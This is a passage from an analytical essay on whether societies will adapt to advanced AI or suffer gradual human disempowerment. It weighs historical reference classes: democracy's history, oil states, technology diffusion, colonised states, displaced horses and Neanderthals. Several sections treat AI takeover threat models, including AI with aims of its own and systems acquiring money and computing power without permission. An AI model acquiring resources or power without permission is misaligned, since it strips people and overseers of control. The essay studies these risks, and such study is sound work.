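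But need may not have been the cause. The enslaved workers of the cotton boom gained nothing from being needed, because they could not withhold their labour. In the American South of the 1950s and 1960s, cotton-picking machines removed most of the demand for field hands. The economists Lee Alston and Joseph Ferrie argue that Southern politicians then stopped blocking federal welfare programmes, which they had opposed because the programmes would have made workers less dependent on planters. Black Southerners regained the vote in the same period. Landowners elsewhere may also have had less reason to support autocrats once they no longer needed a large, cheap and obedient workforce. Countries with more mechanised farming tend to be more democratic, though this is only a correlation.

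In these cases people gained rights as their old employers came to need them less. They could also leave, and many field hands moved to cities where other employers wanted them and where they could vote. If AI replaced people in nearly every role, they might have no such place to go.

Pensioners are another difficult case for Kulveit and colleagues. They mostly don't work or fight, yet rich democracies spend heavily on them, partly because many of them vote and partly because younger voters expect to grow old. Votes can evidently protect people whose labour nobody needs, at least while those people are a minority with working relatives.

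### Garfinkel's bet against democracy

Garfinkel (2021) points out in *Is democracy a fad?* that nearly all states were dictatorships for about five thousand years, and that democracy has been common for only about two hundred. Trends of that length often reverse. Democracy in ancient Greece largely disappeared after a few centuries, and witch-hunting in early modern Europe rose and vanished within about two centuries. But Christianity and Islam have lasted far longer, so the age of a trend alone is not much of a guide to whether it will continue.

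Garfinkel then applies Acemoglu and Robinson's theory to automation. Landed elites feared democracy because voters could divide up their estates. Industrialists had less to fear, since a factory is hard to divide and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. They also gained from public schools. Crowded cities and mass armies also made it more dangerous for elites to refuse ordinary people's demands. Automation could reverse both changes. Strikes would be pointless and machines might put down revolts, while a population living on welfare payments would have more reason to vote for radical redistribution. Elites would then have more to lose from democracy, and ending it would be less risky for them.

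Garfinkel estimates about a four in five chance that, if people and states still exist in a thousand years, a substantially smaller share of people will live in democracies. He gives examples of trends that reversed but doesn't count how many lasted, which weakens his argument. He has suggested compiling a database of historical trends, and noted that historians probably write less about the short-lived ones. If so, the record makes trends look more durable than they are, and correcting this survivorship bias would strengthen his pessimism. A more serious problem is that his theory is hard to confirm, as he admits. Von Knebel (2026) likewise argues in *Tearing at the Seams?* that modern democracies arose under unusual conditions that may not last.

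### Oil and diamonds as a test

Some governments already depend relatively little on their people because their income comes from oil or minerals. Political scientists call them rentier states, and Kulveit and colleagues cite them as a partial preview of states whose income comes from AI. The resource curse is the claim that such income harms a country's politics or economy.

Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exporters were less democratic than otherwise similar countries. Their governments could use oil money to keep taxes low, buy support and pay for strong security forces. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected in 2011 that many oil exporters had been autocratic before they found oil. Haber and Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods, some from as early as 1800, and found that growing oil income did not generally make a country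 less democratic. Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied that the harm appeared only after about 1970, when governments took over their oil industries and began to keep most of the money. This fits the explanation that oil money lets governments rely less on taxpayers, since it can do so only if the government receives it.

Norway and Botswana are the usual counter-examples. Norway had held elections for more than 150 years when it found a large oilfield in 1969. It puts its oil revenue into a fund and aims to spend only about 3% of the fund's value each year. Botswana found diamonds in 1967, a year after independence, and has held regular elections ever since. In 2024 its ruling party lost for the first time and handed over power peacefully. These cases suggest that good institutions can survive such income if they exist before it arrives, which would help today's democracies as AI spreads.

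But people cite Norway and Botswana because they turned out well, so the two countries show that escape is possible, not how likely it is. Venezuela had abundant oil and four decades of elections before Hugo Chávez and his successor dismantled its democracy. Norway is also a mild test, since most Norwegians work outside the oil industry and pay high taxes. Kuwait and Qatar are closer to what people fear from AI, because oil and gas fund the state and foreigners do most of the work. Their citizens are rich and have generous public services but little political power, and in 2024 Kuwait's emir suspended the elected parliament. An AI economy like theirs might keep its citizens comfortable without giving them much say in government.

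### How quickly AI spreads

Optimists can also reply that people will have time to adapt. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) divide the path from invention to social change into four stages. Developers build models, companies turn them into products, users learn what to do with the products, and organisations and laws change. Each stage can only move so fast, and a better model does little to speed up the last two. Air traffic control, for example, still relies on technology from the mid-twentieth century despite the drawbacks of keeping it.

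*AI as Normal Technology* uses the electrification of factories as its main historical example, according to the technology publisher O'Reilly. Owners at first replaced a central steam engine with a central electric motor and gained little. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the whole factory. It took until around 1920, nearly forty years after the first power stations, for American factories to get about half their power from electricity. In a World Bank presentation of the paper, Narayanan predicts that AI's transformative effects will also unfold "over decades".

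Narayanan and Kapoor warn against confusing access with use. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. Use then rose sharply when GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. A single product decision removed this barrier, but others may be much harder to remove.

Figures from 2026 support Narayanan and Kapoor's view of firms better than their view of individuals. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026, in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, that the share of American firms using AI had risen from about 18% to 22% in eight months. If adoption follows the usual S-shaped curve at that pace, it will take about seven more years to reach 80%. Individuals have adopted AI faster. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, about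 one person in seven, less than four years after it launched ChatGPT. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor had stressed that ChatGPT's growth slowed sharply after its first two months, taking about a year to go from 100 million users to 200 million. The number of users has since risen about sixfold from that 200 million.

Neither figure measures whether anyone still needs people. A firm counts as a user if one employee drafts letters with a chatbot, and a weekly user may only ask for a recipe. The share of income that goes to wages, or the share of tax revenue that comes from wages, would be a better guide.

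Slow diffusion is also compatible with gradual disempowerment, which is slow by definition. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) objects that AI's effects could arrive gradually at first without being continuous with those of past technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim to see that far ahead. They compare themselves to people at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for factories but not for computers. They also say they are more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that its model Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic produced the estimate with its own models, so the figure needs independent checking.

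### Who would lose power

The post *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that governments may neglect citizens they no longer need, but doubts that everyone would lose power. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If they do, competition between easily copied workers should push their wages down towards the cost of running them, and governments could tax the rest. Either way, people would still have most of the money, and so decide what the economy and culture produce. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could also ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and could agree to stop.

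The post therefore predicts that power will become concentrated in a few hands. It estimates that the disempowerment of all humans, despite AI doing what its owners want, is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals. It also recommends leaving much of the work until later, because a gradual problem will be easier to understand once it has begun.

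Kulveit replied under the post that formal power need not be real power. For example, Britain's tax authority collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has almost no say over it. Another commenter answered that English kings lost their power by force rather than gradually, since Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I and James II fled an invasion. A further reply, defending Kulveit, argued that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, but someone who lives entirely on investments depends on the state to protect those investments.

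The post makes a good case that some people could keep control. That gives little support to the adaptation argument, which is about whole societies. If a few hundred people kept their power and billions lost theirs, most people would not call it successful adaptation.

### Resistance and its timing

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. Kulveit and his co-authors describe companies, states and cultures pushing one another towards AI while the public remains passive. Jedlička says that people in the past have interpreted what was happening to them and organised against it, as the Luddites and the Swing rioters did. Voters who blame AI for lay-offs may act on that belief even when bad management was the real cause. Many of the workers now under threat are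 highly skilled and may organise better than weavers could. He expects several paths, because resistance would differ between the European Union, China and the United States.

This criticism is partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues do propose countermeasures, including compulsory human oversight and taxes on AI revenue, but they treat protest mainly as something that automated security forces could prevent. They also explain why resistance in one country might not be enough. A country that held AI back could fall behind economically, leaving the strongest economies where people had the least influence. Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of the Luddites and the Swing rioters was often short-lived.

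One of his modern examples was more successful. In 2023 Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days and won limits on the use of AI, including a rule that studios can't force them to use it. They had leverage because the studios still needed scripts from them. Strikes work only when the employer needs the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove that need.

Resistance is therefore likely to work best early, while most people still have jobs and armies still consist of people. People could use that time to win lasting legal rights or part ownership of AI companies. Similarly, the workers in Acemoglu and Robinson's theory wanted the vote because they knew they would not always be able to threaten a revolution.

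## What a fair reference class would contain

Anyone who puts a probability on adaptation has to choose a reference class, whether or not rulers still need their people, and different classes give very different probabilities.

### The reference class problem

The logician John Venn described the difficulty of choosing a reference class in the nineteenth century. Suppose an insurer wants to know whether a 60-year-old man who smokes and runs marathons will reach 80. The survival rates for men his age, for smokers and for marathon runners will all differ. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class that has reliable statistics, but that doesn't help an insurer who has good figures for smokers and for runners but none for smokers who run.

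Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects every useful account of probability, including those that don't define it as a frequency. Someone who thinks of probability as a degree of belief can avoid it only by allowing any consistent set of beliefs, and then her probabilities give nobody a reason to act on them. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) agrees that calling a probability a degree of belief doesn't solve the problem, because we still need to know which facts should constrain the belief. So a forecaster who says his 80% chance of successful adaptation to AI is only a personal estimate still has to explain what it is based on.

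According to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, making many predictions at once helps but doesn't settle any individual case. An insurer with 100,000 customers can look at those it gave a 70% chance of surviving, check whether about 70% did, and correct its method if they didn't. A forecaster of the AI transition can't do this, because there is only one transition to predict.

### How forecasters choose a class

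In 1993 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo distinguished an inside view, which predicts a project's outcome from its own plans, from an outside view, which looks at how similar projects turned out. Kahneman had once worked with a group writing a school curriculum in Israel. The group expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. One member, an expert on curricula, then recalled that about 40% of similar groups had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's group took eight more years. The expert's answer was useful partly because he counted the groups that had given up.

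Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large construction projects, turned the outside view into a procedure. A planner picks a class of finished projects, works out the distribution of their costs and places the new project in it. The 58 railway projects he studied went over budget by about 45% on average. Under guidance he helped write for the British government in 2004, railway planners were to add 40% to their estimates for an even chance of staying within budget, and 57% for a four-in-five chance.

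This works well for railways because planners have dozens of similar cases, can measure the outcome in money, and broadly agree on what a railway is. Forecasters of AI have none of these advantages, but the outside view is still a useful check on a persuasive story. Somebody convinced by a detailed account of how AI will take power from people, or of how institutions will cope, should ask how often equally detailed accounts have come true.

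### Lists of general-purpose technologies

The most developed reference class is the one economists call general-purpose technologies. In the 1990s, Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg defined a general-purpose technology as one that people use across most of an economy, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions. *Economic Transformations* (2005), by Richard Lipsey, Kenneth Carlaw and Clifford Bekar, names 24 of them, from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology. Ten date from the ten thousand years before about 1750, and the other fourteen from the 250 years after it.

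The list is hard to reproduce. In *Economic Transformations*, a review of the book, Mokyr (2006) asks why the list includes ships but not screws, since almost every machine needs screws. He also finds "few doubts or qualms" in the book about being Whiggish or Eurocentric, although he largely agrees with its explanation of why Europe grew rich first.

The economic historian Alexander Field made a broader attack on the idea of general purpose technologies. He pointed out that the cotton gin had huge effects despite having only one purpose, while the felt-tipped pen has many uses but changed little. He also compared eleven published lists of general purpose technologies. Ristuccia and Solomou (2010) report in *General Purpose Technologies and Economic Growth* that only steam, electricity and information technology appeared on all eleven. They agree with Field that the criteria are "at best subjective",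 and they doubt that steam belongs. Even in 1870, more than 150 years after Thomas Newcomen's first engine, coal mines, cotton mills and metal works used two thirds of Britain's steam power.

Defenders of the concept reply that every classification has borderline cases. They say a technology should qualify by how it works and what other inventions depend on it, regardless of its effect on growth. Lasers would then count, because people use them everywhere from supermarkets to hospitals, though they never disrupted the economy. The felt-tipped pen wouldn't, because it has close substitutes. This is a good answer for economists who want to model growth, but identifying a technology this way still takes decades of hindsight, because other inventions need time to come to depend on it.

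Most people who place AI in this class use the short version of the list. In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, an article in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Kishtainy (2025) sets AI beside steam, electricity and information technology and expects its full economic impact to take time. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) divide technologies more finely. Some, like the light bulb, raise productivity until everyone has them. Others keep raising it, either by making other inventions possible, like the dynamo, or by improving research, like the microscope. They think generative AI, which produces text, images and code, has features of both the dynamo and the microscope.

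Both articles are about productivity, and economists designed the class to explain growth, not to show who keeps political influence. The 24 technologies include lean production but not gunpowder, the cotton gin or nuclear weapons, all of which did more than lean production to settle who had power over whom. A class for testing gradual disempowerment would have to include technologies that changed how much rulers and employers needed people.

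Limiting the reference class to widely used technologies excludes airships and others that never spread. This is less of a problem than it looks, because the worry about gradual disempowerment is based on the assumption that AI will spread through the economy. Technologies that did spread are therefore the right comparison.

The same technology can have different effects even among rich countries. Ristuccia and Solomou measured how much electricity factories used per worker in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan before the Second World War. In the early 1920s, factories in the other four countries used about as much per worker as American factories had in 1907. In the published version of the study, Ristuccia and Solomou (2014) found no general boost to productivity from electric power, only gains that varied widely between countries and industries. A fair reference class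 therefore needs a separate entry for each society, which makes electricity at least five cases.

### A procedure for scoring the cases

A fairer study could go like this:

1. Choose the technologies by a written rule before looking at what happened to anyone, and include weapons.
2. For each technology, list every society it reached, and every group within them whose living or standing it threatened.
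3. Start the clock when the technology reached that society, which may be long after its invention.
4. After 25, 50 and 100 years, score three things separately: whether institutions survived, whether living standards rose, and how much political influence ordinary people had.
5. Where evidence is missing, write "unknown" and keep the case.
6. Record which cases influenced one another.

Twenty-five years covers most of a working life, and after a hundred years almost nobody who remembers the old way is still alive. Ideally, the scorers would not know which side of the AI debate their scores would help.

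A reference class can give different results depending on whether it scores the whole world or each society separately. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) reviews seven upheavals, from the invention of writing to the internet, and finds that societies eventually brought every disruptive shift under new norms and institutions. One of the seven is the Columbian Exchange, the movement of people, crops, animals and diseases across the Atlantic after 1492, which he describes as "absorbed within evolving state and market dynamics". By one recent estimate, the population of the Americas fell from about 60 million to 6 million in little more than a century, mostly through disease. The Aztec and Inca empires disappeared. Makrehchi mentions "massive demographic shifts" and claims only that history never broke down completely. That is true of the world as a whole, but scoring each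 society separately would add hundreds of failures.

When a reference class includes cases with unknown outcomes, its success rate is a range rather than a single figure. Suppose a list has 40 societies, of which 18 adjusted, 10 did not, and 12 left too little evidence to tell. The success rate is 64% if the unknown cases are dropped. If they are kept, it could be anywhere from 45% to 75%, and the lower end is more likely if failed societies left fewer records.

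The last step deals with an objection that the scientist Francis Galton raised in the 1880s, when the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs in some 350 societies. Galton asked how many of them had copied their customs from one another. Statisticians have a simple formula for this. If every pair of cases has the same correlation r, then n cases are worth about

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

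independent ones. With r = 0.3, the 24 technologies on Lipsey's list would be worth about three. No number of extra cases could raise that above 1/r, or 3.3. The correlation here is invented, but railways and iron steamships were both applications of the steam engine, and all three are on the list.

### Six states scored

Japan, China, Egypt, the Ottoman Empire, Siam and Ethiopia can serve as a trial reference class. The technology is industrial weaponry, and the count of years starts when each state first faced it in foreign hands: Perry's squadron for Japan, British steamships for China and Egypt, Russian shell guns for the Ottomans, a British envoy's steam warship for Siam and a British expedition with breech-loading rifles for Ethiopia. The columns on independence and the old regime show scores after 25, 50 and 100 years. Income estimates for the earlier dates are too rough for most of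 the six, so the last two columns cover only the position after 100 years.

| State | Start | Independent | Old regime in place | Income per person higher | Most adults could vote freely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1853 | Yes, yes, yes | No, no, no | Yes | Yes |
| China | 1840 | Yes, yes, partly | Yes, yes, no | No | No |
| Egypt | 1840 | Yes, no, partly | Yes, yes, yes | Probably | No |
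| Ottoman Empire | 1853 | Yes, yes, yes | Yes, yes, no | Yes | Yes |
| Siam | 1855 | Yes, yes, yes | Yes, yes, partly | Probably | No |
| Ethiopia | 1868 | Yes, yes, yes | Yes, yes, yes | Unknown | No |

Egypt counts as independent in 1865 because it ran its own affairs under the sultan's nominal rule, and as partly independent in 1940 because British troops were still there. The score for Ethiopia's old regime refers to the monarchy.

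If "partly" and "probably" count as successes, all six states were independent after 100 years, but only three of the old regimes were still in place, and most adults could vote freely in just two of the countries. After 50 years, five of the states were independent, five of the old regimes were still in place, and most adults could not vote freely in any of the countries.

Voting rights are a demanding measure of political influence and a poor guide to what people had lost. None of these states let most of its people vote at the start of the period, so the scores can only stay level or rise. Peasants in 1850 did have some influence, because rulers feared riots and needed taxes, but nobody has measured how much of it they kept. How much influence people keep is the outcome that matters most for gradual disempowerment, and the historical record is weakest on it.

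The dates of the independence checks also affect the result. Japan passes the last check by a single year, and Ethiopia passes all three because none fell during the Italian occupation. If losing independence at any point in the century counted as failure, at least Japan, Egypt and Ethiopia would fail.

Weighting by population changes the result even more. In 1850 the six states had very roughly 510 million people, about 430 million of them in China. Four of the six states, or 67%, had probably raised income per person after a century, but those four had only about 14% of the people. Old regimes had survived in three states, which had under 4% of the people. A weighted score therefore mostly reflects what happened in China. Writers should say whether they mean to describe the typical person, which requires a weighted score, or the typical state, which requires an unweighted one.

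Six cases would be too few to estimate the success rate precisely, even if historians had drawn them at random. With three successes in six, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 12% to 88%. The cases also weren't independent, since Britain fought or threatened all six, and some of Japan's gains were losses for China.

These six states are not a random sample either. Historians compare them because each had an army, a treasury and enough time to attempt reform. Adding four others shows how much that selection matters. Punjab first fought a British army in 1845, France attacked Vietnam in 1858 and Korea in 1866, and the Zulu kingdom fought Britain in 1879. None of the four was independent 50 years later, so including them lowers the share of states independent at that point from five in six to five in ten. But these four are well-known defeats, so choosing them is as unfair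 as choosing Japan. Only a complete list of the states that industrial armies reached would give a fair rate. Griffiths and Butcher's work makes such a list possible, but nobody has yet checked which of their hundreds of states were independent after 50 years.

### Horses and other replaced workers

Comparing AI with any of these cases assumes that it is something people use, like steam engines or rifles. Some pessimists instead compare it with machines that took over a whole kind of work, most often the ones that replaced horses.

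The number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million, according to the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee. Railways had replaced the stagecoach but created far more work carrying goods to and from stations. Anyone who studied the record in 1900 would have found that horses had more work than ever after sixty years of steam power and the telegraph. By 1960, after cars, lorries and tractors had spread, only about 3 million were left. In England, the number of working horses peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and fell below 2 million by 1924, according to Gregory Clark. He notes that there was always some wage at which employers would have kept the rest, but it was too low to pay for their feed.

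The history of horses is a good warning against relying on an unbroken run of successes. Horses did well out of new machines as long as horses were still needed to complete the job, and nobody could have told from the earlier record when that would end.

Unlike horses, however, people can learn another trade, own shares in a tractor company or vote for a pension. Tractors also displaced American farm workers, who fell from about 40% of the labour force in 1900 to under 2% today, but most of them or their children found other jobs. The blog post *Hooray! Post-Fordism Is Finally Here!*, by an economic historian, takes agriculture as its model of automation and discusses whether AI will raise the demand for workers or replace them. The comparison with horses holds only if AI will do every job for which people might retrain, and in that case the history of farm workers gives no reason to expect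 that displaced workers will find other jobs.

There is also effectively only one case. Engines replaced horses, oxen, mules and camels in dozens of countries, but it was the same change each time. Horses never had political influence to lose, so their history is evidence about the demand for labour but not about government.

### Contact with a stronger society

Other pessimists compare the arrival of AI with the arrival of Europeans in the Americas or Australia. This assumes that AI systems, or the people who control them, will act as a separate group with interests of their own. The comparison also has to exclude the effects of disease, which killed many more people than weapons did and has no obvious equivalent in AI.

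Outcomes vary more than the famous conquests suggest. Portuguese traders brought muskets to Japan in 1543. Japanese smiths were soon making their own, and in 1639 the shogun expelled the Portuguese for good. Japan was then a populous, well-armed country dealing with a few ships from the other side of the world, so the gap in power was much smaller than in 1853.

Hawaii may be a closer parallel to gradual disempowerment than Mexico or Peru. The kingdom adopted a written constitution and welcomed foreign planters, who grew rich by exporting sugar to the United States. Its royal palace had electric light about four years before the White House. In 1887 an armed group backed by the planters forced a new constitution on the king, which took most of his power and set a property test that kept many Native Hawaiians from voting for the upper house. Planters and businessmen overthrew his successor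 in 1893, after American marines had landed, and the United States annexed the islands in 1898. Native Hawaiians lost control of the economy first, then of the state. The final steps still required armed force, and imported diseases had already killed most of the population.

Contact appears to be the largest of the pessimists' reference classes, with hundreds of entries, but most of them belong to one expansion by a handful of European powers and their settlers over about 450 years. Under the formula for correlated cases, they might be equivalent to only a few independent ones. Earlier expansions, such as those of Rome and the Mongols, would add some variety, though in many of them the conquerors had no great lead in technology.

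### A more capable species

The post *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* asks whether forecasters should look at the appearance of "a new smarter species" instead of technological revolutions. The obvious example is modern humans. When they spread into Europe and western Asia, Neanderthals had lived there for hundreds of thousands of years. The Neanderthals died out about 40,000 years ago, though most people outside Africa still carry around 2% Neanderthal DNA. Researchers disagree about how much of the decline was due to competition rather than a changing climate and small, scattered populations.

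Other kinds of human disappeared too, along with many large animals, but modern humans were the newcomers each time, so these losses count as one case of a much more capable species with many victims. Some animals grew in number because they were useful to us. Dogs far outnumber wolves, and there are more chickens than any other bird, but we can learn little from a population count about how an animal lives or whether it has any choice.

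The comparison with Neanderthals and modern humans requires the most assumptions. AI would need goals of its own and the ability to pursue them without human help. Neanderthals also didn't design modern humans, test them or decide where they could live, whereas people can still design and test AI and decide where to use it. Someone who expects people to keep that control should give this reference class very little weight, but if people lose it, steam and electricity become poor guides.

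### Mixing the classes

A forecaster can use several classes by estimating a success rate for each and averaging the rates, weighted by how well each class fits AI. As a hypothetical example, suppose two forecasters agree that societies adjust 80% of the time to general-purpose technologies, 50% when machines replace a whole kind of labour, 25% after contact with a stronger society and 5% when a more capable species arrives. The first forecaster gives the classes weights of 60%, 20%, 15% and 5%, and gets a 62% chance of adjusting to AI. The second uses 20%, 30%, 30% and 20%, and gets about 40%.

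The two forecasters agree on all the history and still differ by 22 points, because the weights depend on what AI is like. Better archives could correct the rates, but evidence for the weights has to come from AI itself. If wages kept their share of national income while AI took over more tasks, both forecasters should move weight away from the horses. If AI systems began to acquire money and computing power without permission, they should move some weight towards the classes in which the newcomer had aims of its own.
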